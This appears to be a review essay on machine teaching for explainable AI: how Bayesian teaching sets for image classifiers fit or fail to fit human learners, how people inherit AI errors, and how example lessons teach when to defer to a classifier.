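Bayesian teaching assumes that a person differs from the classifier mainly in not having seen its training data. In the ImageNet experiment, the learner model shared the classifier's image features and lacked only the centres of the two categories. The participants, by contrast, did not have the classifier's features, but many of them already knew what a barn looks like.

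### Why the mismatch matters most for errors

The learner model starts from even odds between the two labels, and a person usually doesn't. Suppose someone gives the classifier's label a probability p before seeing any examples, and then judges the examples exactly as the learner model does. If the simulated fidelity of the examples is q, Bayes' rule gives the person's final probability for the classifier's label:

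r = p × q ÷ [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

When p is 0.5, r equals q, so the learner model describes someone with no opinion about the photograph. The table applies the formula to the three teaching sets from the worked example. In the last two columns, the person starts out 95% sure that the classifier will give the true label.

| Teaching set | No opinion (p = 0.5) | Classifier right (p = 0.95) | Classifier wrong (p = 0.05) |
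|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 9% | 65% | 0.5% |
| Typical | 62% | 97% | 8% |
| Persuasive | 87% | 99% | 26% |

The learner model's forecast for the persuasive set is 87%. The person ends up at 99% if the classifier is right, so the wrong starting point does no harm, but ends up at 26% and still predicts "Barn" if the classifier is wrong. To bring the person to 80% in that case, the examples would need a simulated fidelity of about 0.99. Two flagpoles at exactly the photograph's position and two barns at −4 would just be enough, but only about 2% of barns lie that far out.

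This calculation still assumes that the person and the classifier find the same photographs similar, which is least likely when the classifier makes an error. The classifier placed the barn photograph at 0, closer to the flagpoles. A person would place it among the barns, say at −2. For a learner who sees it there, the persuasive set has a simulated fidelity of only 0.08, because the photograph is now close to the two barn examples and the images chosen to teach "Flagpole" strongly support "Barn". When the classifier labels a barn correctly, both it and the person place the photograph near other barns, so the same examples work for both.

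If people differed from the learner model only in their starting beliefs, better examples should still have improved their predictions of errors. Someone who initially gives the model's error a probability of one third, roughly the specificity of the group without explanations, would give it 5% after seeing examples with a simulated fidelity of 0.1 and 82% after seeing examples with 0.9. In the ImageNet experiment, simulated fidelity had no detectable effect on predictions of errors, so differences between people's features and the learner model's were probably a large part of the problem.

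*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), a study with 480 people, supports the emphasis on features. It measured alignment, or how closely a machine teacher's similarity judgments matched those of its students. Students generally learned more accurately when alignment was higher. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with an error rate of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8. The study measured how well people learned categories but did not test how well they anticipated a classifier's mistakes.

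### Different expertise

A radiologist and a medical student need different examples, but the experiments on Bayesian teaching used one learner model for everyone. I-CEE, the method that Rong and colleagues compared with Bayesian teaching, fits a separate model to each user. It first finds visual concepts in the classifier's features. The user then labels some images, and I-CEE estimates how much the user relies on each concept, as a weight between 0 and 1. Finally, it selects the training images for which adding the classifier's saliency map most reduces the user model's confidence in the classifier's label.

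Rong and colleagues based this last step on the hypercorrection effect, the finding that people learn especially well when corrected on mistakes they were confident about. If the effect carries over to classifiers, a person who is sure that a photograph shows a barn may be easier to teach than Bayes' rule implies. But this requires telling them the classifier's answer, and participants in the barn experiment were not told it.

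On traffic signs, participants who saw I-CEE's examples predicted the classifier's labels correctly more often than those who saw Bayesian teaching's, by 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.007). The classifier labeled about 99% of the signs correctly, so this gain came almost entirely from correct labels. The evidence on errors is the six-point advantage on misclassified birds, for which Rong and colleagues report no significance test.

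The experiment also did not adapt the examples to the actual participants. Rong and colleagues selected them for an imaginary user who could tell apart only two groups among four similar classes, then gave participants a warm-up task to make them think like that user. A simpler explanation for Bayesian teaching's worse results may be that, according to Rong and colleagues, its traffic-sign examples brought out the important features of only two of the four classes. Taking a few examples from every class might have closed much of the gap.

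The better evidence for tailoring examples to the user comes from simulations. A simulated user who distinguished objects only by colour learned to predict the classifier well from examples chosen for that user, but poorly from examples chosen for a user who relied on shape. This confirms that the method works when the user model is correct, but does not show that the user model is correct for people.

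### Limited memory

People also remember examples imperfectly. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) built this limit into a learner model and tested its recommendations on 600 people, who learned to sort lines into shorter and longer ones.

In their model, a learner compares a new line with every line from training. Each one adds support for its own category, and the support falls off exponentially with the difference in length. If L is the total support for "long" and S the total for "short", including a constant for background noise, then

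probability of "long" = L^γ ÷ (L^γ + S^γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) represents the learner's capacity. When the ratio of L to S is 1.2 to 1, a learner with γ = 4.8 answers "long" 71% of the time, while one with γ = 48 almost always does. Patil and colleagues obtained 4.8 by fitting the model to people's answers in an earlier experiment, and multiplied it by ten to represent a learner with almost unlimited capacity.

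They then searched for the best set of 20 training lines for each learner. For the limited learner, the best set had the short lines bunched together far from the border between the categories, and the long lines bunched together on the other side. For the high-capacity learner, this set was no better than one with the lines spread out or one with all of them close to the border.

| Training lines | Predicted error, limited capacity | Predicted error, high capacity |
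|---|---|---|
| Bunched far from the border | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread out | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Bunched near the border | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

The participants resembled the limited learner. Those who trained on lines near the border did even worse than those who saw random lines, although 97% of participants could distinguish the two lines nearest the border when they saw them side by side. A designer who relied on the high-capacity model would not have expected this. However, participants did not do significantly better with the set that was best for the limited learner than with the spread-out set (p ≈ 0.42), so the learner model was more useful for avoiding a bad set than for finding the best one.

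The selected training lines all had their true labels, and the recommendation could work poorly for teaching errors. In the worked example, the barns that the classifier mistakes for flagpoles lie mostly just past the border. Examples far from the border are easy to remember and make the categories clear, but they leave out the cases the classifier gets wrong. Memory probably mattered little in the barn experiment because the four examples appeared next to the photograph. It would matter more if people had to study the examples before making predictions.

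### Features that the classifier ignores

A person may draw the wrong lesson from an example because of a detail the classifier doesn't use. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed*, using a neural network that had learned logical rules from images of letters. The rules joined simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and the letters could be rotated or resized.

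Suppose the rule is "contains an A but no B", and both positive examples happen to have a large A. A person might conclude that the A must be large. A learner model that represents only which letters are present can't predict this mistake, so a system that uses it to select examples won't favor ones with letters of different sizes.

Håvardstun and colleagues' learner model assumes that people have a strong prior over rules. This prior is based on Karnaugh maps, a standard technique for simplifying logical expressions. People identified the rules more successfully from the selected examples than from random ones. The researchers also examined the effect of telling people which features are essential.

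Telling people which features are relevant makes them more like the learner model, which may be easier than making the model more like them. This works for letters because a designer can list the relevant features in a sentence. No one has such a list for ResNet-50, and a saliency map is only a partial substitute because it covers a single photograph.

### Mistakes in reasoning and missing updates

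Even a person with the right features and the right starting beliefs may not reason as Bayes' rule requires. People make mistakes when they check a conclusion against examples, but *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) points out that research on explaining AI by examples generally assumes they never do. When Ham and colleagues showed learners a necklace and asked which three bead patterns it was meant to teach, 30% of the answers were inconsistent with the necklace on the screen. A Bayesian learner would give each of those answers a probability of zero, though some of the learners may not have been paying attention.

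People may also not change their minds at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, they gave the same estimate as before.

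On average, the estimates moved about half as far as a Bayesian calculation implied (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be full agreement). Among the estimates that changed, the slope was 0.949. The overall average is lower because many people reported no change, while a smaller number changed by about the right amount. Biswas and colleagues warn that the second figure doesn't prove people are nearly Bayesian, because it excludes every estimate that stayed the same. Some people who reported no change may also have changed their minds slightly but rounded to the same number.

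If people respond to teaching examples in the same way, a learner model could be right about the average and wrong about almost everyone. Suppose the persuasive set would move a person from 5% to 26%, but only one person in three responds to it. The average rises to 12%, although each person is at either 5% or 26%. The one-in-three figure may not apply to four photographs without feedback, because Biswas and colleagues studied beliefs about an AI's general accuracy and gave people feedback. They also found that people were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected, so surprising examples may have an advantage that Bayes' rule does not capture.

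### What human teachers do differently

Comparing a program's examples with those of human teachers can show what a learner model lacks. In the necklace experiment, necklaces selected by Ham and colleagues' teaching model multiplied the odds of a learner recovering more of the patterns by about 1.4, compared with random necklaces containing the same patterns. Necklaces made by people improved on the model's by about the same factor.

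To teach the patterns 00, 100 and 101, where the digits stand for two colours of bead, people tended to make the necklace 0010010100, which presents the three patterns in order with nothing in between. The model preferred 1000000101, which contains the same patterns but has extra beads in the middle. Adding a preference for showing patterns in order from left to right made the model fit the teachers' choices better. Ham and colleagues did not test the improved model's necklaces on learners, so it is unclear how much of the difference in learning the order of the patterns explains.

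People also choose examples for their variety. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, 24 adults chose pictures of imaginary creatures to teach someone a species. Each species varied gradually between two extremes. Participants most often chose the creature in the middle when they were allowed one picture, and the pair at the extremes when they were allowed two. The learner model in the ImageNet experiment can't represent this preference, because it uses only the sum of the two examples from each category.

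The same study compared two networks as models of how people see the creatures. Features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, generally matched people's choices better than features from ResNet-50, the network behind several of the Bayesian teaching experiments. When the selection rule favoured both coverage and variety, the average error in predicting the typicality of people's choices was 0.066 for the transformer and 0.095 for ResNet-50. But the two networks' lowest errors in predicting the variety of people's choices were almost identical. The study did not have anyone learn from the chosen pictures, so it is evidence about what people think will help a learner, which may differ from what does help.

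### Language models in place of a learner model

Instead of building a learner model, a designer might try asking a language model what a person would conclude. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models consider a learner's knowledge when they teach. In each trial, the language model received a map of connected points with rewards and the route a learner had taken through it. The learner knew only some of the connections, and the language model could reveal one more. To choose well, it had to infer from the route which connections the learner didn't know.

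For most of the language models, an idealised teacher that makes this inference described their choices better than simple rules such as revealing a connection between points with high rewards. During a training phase, Harootonian and colleagues also asked the language models to begin by marking three connections that the learner probably didn't know, a step that had improved human teachers' choices in an earlier experiment. The language models marked plausible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

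The learner in this experiment was a program that always took the best route it knew, and the language models' instructions described how it behaved. Their success is evidence that they can reason about a learner when given a description of it. To replace the learner model in the barn experiment, a language model would have to know which photographs a person finds similar and how sure that person is of seeing a barn. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer among the strongest.

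*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests more directly whether models can stand in for people. It gave 14 language models that accept both images and text tasks adapted from earlier studies of explanations. In one of these studies, people learning to make predictions about blood alcohol content were 59.0% accurate with a control explanation, 61.4% with a causal one and 63.6% with a counterfactual one. The results of 13 of the 14 models correlated positively with people's, and eight models put the three explanations in the same order as people did. Random ordering would produce a positive correlation half the time and the correct order one time in six. The models did better than that, but ranking three kinds of explanation is much easier than predicting which four photographs will persuade someone that a classifier mistook a barn for a flagpole.

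In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues object in principle to simulating users with machine learning because a learned simulation is itself a black box. A designer can't know whether it will be accurate for new kinds of explanation, or find out why it fails.

### Fitting the learner model to people

The researchers address this mismatch by measuring what people believe and building the learner model from those measurements. They did this for saliency maps in the experiment with 89 photographs. Instead of giving the learner model even odds as its starting belief, as they had earlier, they used the share of people who expected each label, taken from the predictions of the 41 participants who saw no explanation.

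To model how people interpret a map, they asked another 137 people to outline the parts of each photograph that mattered for a given label. Some did this for the true label and others for the alternative. The learner model compares the classifier's map with the average outline for each label. If s₁ is the map's similarity to the outlines for "Flagpole" and s₂ its similarity to those for "Barn", the map multiplies the odds of "Flagpole" by

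e^(λ × (s₁ − s₂))

λ (lambda) determines how strongly people respond to differences in similarity, and it is the only parameter Yang and colleagues had to fit. In an invented example where the map highlights the weathervane, with s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.3 and λ = 5, the odds of "Flagpole" increase about twelvefold, which raises the person's probability for that label from 5% to 39%.

The model's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers across the photographs (0.86). Part of that correlation must come from the starting beliefs, since people who see a map still answer partly as they would have without it. But the full model also predicted answers more accurately than the starting beliefs alone, reducing the mean squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). It predicted that the maps would raise fidelity on the classifier's errors by 12 percentage points, close to the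 measured 14, although it had no information about which labels were wrong. So a learner model fitted to people can predict how they respond to explanations of errors.

No one appears to have shown that such a model helps *choose* explanations of errors. Yang and colleagues used their model to predict responses to maps they had already made, and the model does not apply to teaching sets.

To build a version for teaching sets, designers could measure starting beliefs in the same way, by asking people to predict the classifier's labels without examples. They would also need to know how similar people find each target photograph to the candidate examples. With two categories of 1,000 images, this would take 2,000 comparisons for one target and 300,000 for an experiment with 150 trials. It would be more practical to collect far fewer judgements, use them to reweight a network's features, and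 test the result on new photographs, including ones that the classifier got wrong. Fitting the model to individuals would take more data. *CoAX* (2026), which models how individual users reason with a different kind of explanation, collected 72 test answers from each participant.

Even an accurate learner model might not make errors teachable. For a photograph that everyone recognises as a barn, there might be no set of four correctly labelled examples that brings the model's probability of "Flagpole" close to 0.8. The search would then return nothing, as happened for one of the adversarial photographs. That would still be useful to a designer, who could use a saliency map or tell people the classifier's label instead. With the original learner model, the search returns four photographs with a high score, and the designer has no way of knowing that people will ignore them.

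## Whether people take the model's errors over as their own

Someone can learn that a classifier labels a barn a flagpole and still see a barn. The experiments on Bayesian teaching measured how people expected the classifier to label images, not what they themselves believed the images showed. Doctors in the X-ray experiment did give their own diagnoses, but only before they saw the examples. None of these experiments taught people a model's labels through selected examples and then asked for their own unaided judgement of the images the model got wrong.

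The evidence on whether people adopt the model's errors is therefore indirect. Some researchers used a model to select training images and then tested people's own judgement, but they taught the correct labels. Others tested whether people keep making an AI system's mistakes, but they mostly showed people the system's answers rather than examples.

### Selected images can improve people's own judgement

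*L-WISE* (2024) describes a method for teaching people to recognise unfamiliar image categories, such as moth species or skin lesion types. Novices worked through training images online and then classified new ones. The method relies on a neural network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image, which makes its responses more like a person's.

The program used this network's score for the true category to estimate how hard each training image would be for a person, and it showed easy images before allowing harder ones. It also altered the training images to raise that score, which tends to exaggerate the features that distinguish the category. The alterations became weaker as training went on.

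People who trained this way were significantly more accurate on unaltered, randomly chosen test images than people who had ordinary training. They also finished the same number of training trials faster. They had no help from the network during the test, so their own judgement had improved.

Talbot reports in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models* (2026) that selecting and altering the images both contributed to the gain. Fewer people dropped out when they had this help, so the measured gain would be too small if those who persisted without it were unusually able or motivated. The altered images can contain "hallucinations", features that were not in the original. In a later randomised study of first-year pathology residents, Talbot altered each image in a single step to reduce this problem. The residents showed task-specific benefits in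 learning and retention.

Another of Talbot's experiments is closer to Bayesian teaching because it used a simulated learner to choose the training images. A search program tried many series of images on the simulated learner and kept those that left it most accurate. People who trained on the resulting series did better on a later test, and answered faster, than people who trained without it. However, the images were always meant to teach the correct classification.

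Simulating what a person thinks can also help with verbal explanations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose suitable exercises for others. For one group, a program predicted the answer an average person would give and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. This group's later unaided decisions improved more than those of people who read only the reasons for the AI's choice. The advantage over explanations that used a random alternative answer was only marginally significant, so the prediction itself may have contributed little.

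### What would change with the model's labels

L-WISE taught people the true categories. If it taught the network's labels instead, some training images would have wrong labels, and the order of the images would change too. The network usually gives an image it misclassifies a low score for the true category, so L-WISE treats that image as hard and tends not to show it early. If L-WISE used the score for the network's own label, an image that the network confidently misclassified would count as easy and appear early. L-WISE would then alter it to look even more like the wrong category.

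Selected examples could mislead a novice even if all their labels were correct. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, a novice who has never seen a barn or a flagpole might still judge similarity as the classifier does and treat the four examples as typical of their categories. Like the learner model, this novice would put the border between the categories halfway between the two predicted curves. The classifier's border is at −0.25, so it mislabels 4% of the barns.

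| Teaching set | Person's border | Barns called flagpoles | Flagpoles called barns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | −0.22 | 4% | 4% |
| Persuasive, all labels correct | −0.89 | 13% | 1% |
| Persuasive, with two barns labelled as flagpoles | −1.22 | 22% | Under 1% |

The persuasive set leads the person to the intended label for one photograph, but it also makes them mislabel about three times as many barns as the classifier does. When the set includes two mislabelled barns, they mislabel more than five times as many. The program chose the examples to explain a single borderline case, and they give a distorted picture of the categories.

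This is a prediction from the learner model, not an experimental result. People might discount the examples if they knew how the program had selected them. Teaching sets for errors in the opposite direction would move the border back, so the distortion could partly cancel out over many photographs. There is better evidence that wrong labels do harm. In the earlier study of machine teachers, a high error rate cancelled out the benefit of much closer alignment.

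### Keeping an AI system's mistakes after it is gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease. Each "tissue sample" was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone had to pass a practice round before going on.

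Some participants then classified 60 samples, each shown with a recommendation from a supposed AI system above it. The recommendation was correct for 50 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells. These ten were negative under the first rule, but the system labeled them positive. A comparison group classified the same samples without recommendations.

In the second and third experiments, the researchers removed the recommendations and asked people to continue alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the procedure with a system that misclassified the samples with 60% dark cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the system got wrong.

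| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | With AI at first | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | Never with AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | With AI at first | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third | With AI at first, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | With AI at first, warned of errors | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | Never with AI | 4% | 6% |

In the third 2023 experiment, the comparison group worked alone first and misclassified 7% of these samples. Participants who started with the AI system misclassified far more of them when they later worked alone, although they knew the rule and could see the cells.

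Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have needed time to return to careful work after relying on the recommendations, or they may have learned the system's mistake. General carelessness does not fit the results well, because in both experiments people who had used the system misclassified no more than 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to an even split as samples with 40%. Their answers look more as if they had moved the border between positive and negative.

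People who had used the system also extended its mistake to samples it had never classified, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, they put 58% of these samples in the category the system had wrongly favoured, compared with 43% in the group that had not used it. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%.

These participants adopted the system's errors in the sense that they gave its wrong label as their own answer. Some may have judged the number of dark cells correctly but concluded that the rule had exceptions, or that the researchers expected the system's answer.

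The 2026 results again show the errors persisting, though they come from the same researchers. The effect of warnings is less clear. Before the task, some participants read that AI systems can be biased and make erroneous recommendations. In the second experiment, the warned group made fewer errors overall. In the third, it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group. Once everyone was working alone, it also did not differ significantly from the group that had never used the system. The warning may therefore have been useful or may have done very little. The instructions in the barn experiment contained a similar warning.

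Similar effects may occur outside the laboratory. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria.

### Learning a tendency instead of copying an answer

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured people's judgements before showing them an AI system's answer to the same question. Participants looked at 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. They then saw a neural network's answer and could change their own.

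The network had learned from other people's answers, which were "sad" 53% of the time, and it exaggerated this slight bias by answering "sad" 65% of the time. Only half of the sets of faces were more sad. The 50 participants chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before they encountered the network. Once they started seeing its answers, their own first answers rose from 50.7% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer on each trial, so they could not have copied it.

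In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. After 30 trials with it, participants' estimates were too high by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 at the start. In a longer follow-up, the bias reached about five points. An accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate. People seem to learn from an AI system's answers, right or wrong, but in this task they adopted only a small part of the error.

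The AI system was part of the task throughout both experiments, so neither tested what happens once it is removed. As in the diagnosis experiments, people also saw the system's answers, which a teaching set does not show.

A third experiment by Glickman and Sharot used images instead of answers. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%.

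This comes closer to teaching by examples, since no one told participants whom the AI system would choose and the pictures were gone when they answered again. However, the program picked the pictures at random, without simulating what anyone would learn from them. The choices also had no correct answers, so the result shows that people's judgement shifted towards the system's output, but not that they adopted an error. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

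### Explanations that change beliefs about the world

The salary experiments in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* are evidence that explaining an AI system's output can also change people's beliefs about the world. Participants imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An invented AI system predicted that he earned less than £30,000. One counterfactual explanation was that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

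The researchers measured causal beliefs by asking whether participants would recommend each change to Tom in the hope of raising his salary. In the first experiment, with 93 people, the explanations had a significant but fairly small effect on these ratings. The effect did not appear for getting an advanced degree or changing sector, which people already thought would help, so those ratings may have been too high to rise much further.

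The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the result and tested a correction. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations rather than the causes of a higher salary. With the note, ratings fell to about the same level as those of people who saw predictions without explanations.

Participants saw the explanation again just before answering each set of questions, so the study did not test what they believed later. The AI system had made no error. Instead, people mistook an accurate description of the system for advice about salaries. People could make a similar mistake with teaching sets by taking examples of how a classifier labels photographs as evidence of what the photographs show.

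There too, it might help to add a note that the program chose the examples to explain the classifier's label, which may be wrong. This would probably help more with barns than with breeds of terrier, because someone who can't tell the terriers apart has little besides the examples to judge by.

### Why an accurate assistant might teach less

People are more likely to miss an AI system's mistakes if they have stopped checking its answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how checking affects what people learn. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and tests the model only in simulations.

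The model describes people who use an AI assistant to judge whether evidence supports a claim. After each claim, they read a correct explanation from another source, which shows whether the assistant was right. Their estimate of its reliability combines what they were told with what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ (rho) is the reliability people were told to expect, n is the number of answers they have seen, and m is how many of those were right. κ (kappa) is the number of answers the initial statement counts for.

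Suppose that κ is 20 and that two people each see 30 correct answers. One was told that the assistant is always right, and the other that it is right 80% of the time. The first now estimates the assistant's accuracy at 100%, and the second at (16 + 30) ÷ 50 = 92%. The second person has more reason to check the evidence, although both have had the same experience.

In the model, each check adds one unit of learning, even if the person reaches the wrong conclusion. Reading the explanation without checking adds a small fraction of a unit, for example 0.1. If the trusting person checks three of the 30 claims, they gain 5.7 units. If the doubtful person checks nine, they gain 11.1, about twice as much, ignoring what each later forgets. Trattner calls the possibility that people learn less from a more accurate assistant the "accuracy paradox".

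The experiments that Trattner cites support parts of this account. People who have experienced an automated aid's failures check its advice more. In a randomised experiment, school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. These experiments do not show the account's distinctive claim, that greater accuracy alone makes people learn less.

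Learning less is also different from adopting errors. In Trattner's model, people always find out when the assistant was wrong. If they didn't, the same lack of checking could leave more of its mistakes uncorrected. But a more accurate assistant makes fewer mistakes, so the number people adopt could still fall even if they adopt a larger share. If an assistant is wrong in 20% of cases and people adopt 15% of its errors, they adopt three errors per 100 cases. If it is wrong in 5% of cases and they adopt 40% of its errors, they adopt two.

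Teaching sets may encourage more checking than recommendations do, because people have no label to copy. To predict the classifier's label, they have to compare the photograph with the examples. But this comparison also gives them practice in sorting images the way the classifier does, which is wrong when the classifier has made an error.

### When adoption is most likely

Someone who works out the classifier's label from a teaching set then has to decide whether to believe it. Let b be their confidence in the true label beforehand, and t the share of cases in which they think the classifier is right. Suppose there are only two possible labels and the classifier's errors don't depend on what the person sees. If the classifier chose the wrong label, Bayes' rule gives the person's new probability for it:

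(1 − b) × t ÷ [(1 − b) × t + b × (1 − t)]

This probability is above one half whenever t is greater than b, so people should adopt the classifier's label if they trust the classifier more than their own judgment. Someone who is 99% sure of seeing a barn, and thinks the classifier is right 90% of the time, gives its label "Flagpole" a probability of 8%. Someone with the same trust in the classifier who is 60% sure of a terrier's breed gives the classifier's wrong breed a probability of 86%.

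The formula implies that people adopt a model's errors most easily in unfamiliar categories, though this is mostly an inference. The salary experiments offer some support, because explanations had no detectable effect on the two factors that people already considered important. The diagnosis experiments show that unfamiliarity isn't necessary for people to adopt errors. In the third experiment of 2026, people working alone misclassified only about 5% of the samples in question, while most of those with the AI system noticed its mistakes and put its error rate at about 20%. By the formula, they should have trusted themselves, but many had probably stopped looking closely and so never formed a judgement of their own to compare with the system's.

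Glickman and Sharot tested the effect of trust in the source by telling some participants that the network's answers came from another person. When the network disagreed with them, these participants changed their answer 17% of the time, compared with 33% among those who knew it was an AI system. Their first answers also shifted less, reaching 55% "sad" in the last block instead of 61%. In these experiments, people deferred more to an AI system than to a person, though this could change with the task. The mixed results for warnings suggest that a general statement about possible errors does not always reduce this trust.

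A *lack of feedback* should also make people more likely to adopt the model's errors, because nothing corrects their mistaken beliefs. This is an inference too, since none of these studies compared adoption with and without correct feedback. Feedback based on the model's own labels could be worse than none, because it would mark each repeated error as correct.

Showing people examples with the model's wrong labels is the most direct way to teach them its errors if they don't know the categories, but people who do know them may notice the errors. The calculation with barns and flagpoles supports this, but a direct test would have to compare what people learn from the same selected examples when they have the model's labels and when they have the true ones. Showing the true label as well, as in the X-ray experiment, should make even people who are unsure less likely to adopt the model's errors.

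The errors probably also have to follow a pattern that people can learn. The diagnosis system was always wrong about the same kind of sample, and the biased algorithms erred in one direction. An image classifier's mistakes are often less regular. If it calls every barn with a weathervane a flagpole, people could learn that rule from repeated examples, but the barn experiment gave them little chance to.

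## Choosing examples that show where a model fails

Instead of leading people to the model's label, a teaching set can teach them when the model is wrong. For the barn photograph, it would succeed if the person came to expect a mistake and went on calling the building a barn. The two aims lead to different selection rules:

old aim: choose D to maximise P_L(ŷ | x, D)

new aim: choose D to minimise Σ loss(yᵢ, Mᵢ(D))

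In the old rule, P_L is the simulated fidelity of the teaching set D, and ŷ is the target model's label for the image x. In the new rule, yᵢ is the true label of case i, and Mᵢ(D) is the final answer a simulated person gives after seeing D, whether it is their own or the model's. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and is summed over a collection of cases with known true labels.

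Only the new rule uses the true label. If a person ends up calling the barn a flagpole, that counts as a success under the old rule but a failure under the new one. If the person would have called it a barn without seeing the examples, the examples gain no credit under the new rule, however well they teach the person to predict the classifier. The new rule therefore favours examples that stop people from accepting the model's wrong labels or rejecting its right ones.

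### Teaching people when to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) used this kind of rule in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. In their setting, a person decides for each question whether to answer alone or defer, which means letting an AI system answer.

Their learner model simulates that decision. Before the lesson, the simulated person has a habit, such as deferring whenever their own chance of error is above some level. Each teaching example then adds a rule to defer, or not to defer, on similar questions. On a new question, the simulated person follows the majority of the teaching examples that are similar enough, with closer examples counting for more. If none are similar enough, the person falls back on the habit. Each example has its own radius, which determines how similar a question must be for the example's rule to apply.

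The program finds the right lesson for each candidate example by comparing the person's expected error with the AI's. It then builds the teaching set one example at a time, adding the example and radius that most reduce the total loss. If the designer requires every case within a radius to have the same lesson, the set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction in loss possible for a set of its size. This guarantee applies to people whose learning exactly matches the learner model.

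Mozannar and colleagues also ran simulations to test what information about the person the program needs. With 30 examples and full information, simulated learners fell 6.4 percentage points short of the accuracy that ideal deferral would give, compared with 16.7 points without any lesson. Withholding the person's initial habit from the program barely changed the shortfall (6.9 points), but withholding which questions the person tends to get wrong raised it to 13.5 points, removing more than half of the lesson's benefit.

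In lessons for real people, the person first answers the example question, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and the recommendation to defer or not. They next see two contrasting examples, one just inside the radius and one just beyond it with the opposite recommendation, along with ten words typical of the region. Finally, they write a rule in their own words, for instance that the AI is bad at questions about flowers. The rules stay on the screen during the test.

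The researchers tried this on 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The questions covered 11 topics, and a simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Few real systems have errors that divide so neatly by topic. One group of 50 worked through nine selected examples. A second group saw examples chosen with LIME, a popular explanation method, without the contrasting examples or typical words. A third group had no lesson but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding.

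Overall scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, were 58.2 out of 100 with the selected examples, 52.9 with LIME and 57.6 with no lesson. These scores do not show how well people chose when to defer to the AI, but the published averages allow a rough estimate, because the AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions and scored zero on the rest.

| Group | Deferred when the AI was right | Deferred when the AI was wrong |
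|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | 60% | 51% |
| LIME examples | 47% | 44% |
| No lesson, AI's answer visible | 61% | 39% |

By this estimate, people taught with selected examples still let the AI answer half of the questions it got wrong. People who had no lesson but could see the AI's answers did better. But some of them may have pressed the button to let the AI answer just to save effort when they already agreed with it, which would make their choices about when to defer look better than they were. When people answered for themselves, the group with selected examples scored ten points higher than the group with no lesson. Pressing the button on easy questions could also explain part of that difference.

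The written rules are clearer evidence that the lessons taught something. Of the 50 participants with selected examples, 25 correctly identified the AI's strong and weak topics, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Those 25 scored about nine points higher on the test than the rest of their group, though they may just have been more careful. Even with a correct rule in front of them, they deferred to the AI on roughly 47% of the questions it got wrong.

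### From examples to written rules

People had trouble finding the rule themselves, so a follow-up study gave it to them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words. To make the description more precise, the program looked for cases outside the group that matched the description and cases inside it that didn't. For example, "highway at night" became a clear, uncongested highway at night.

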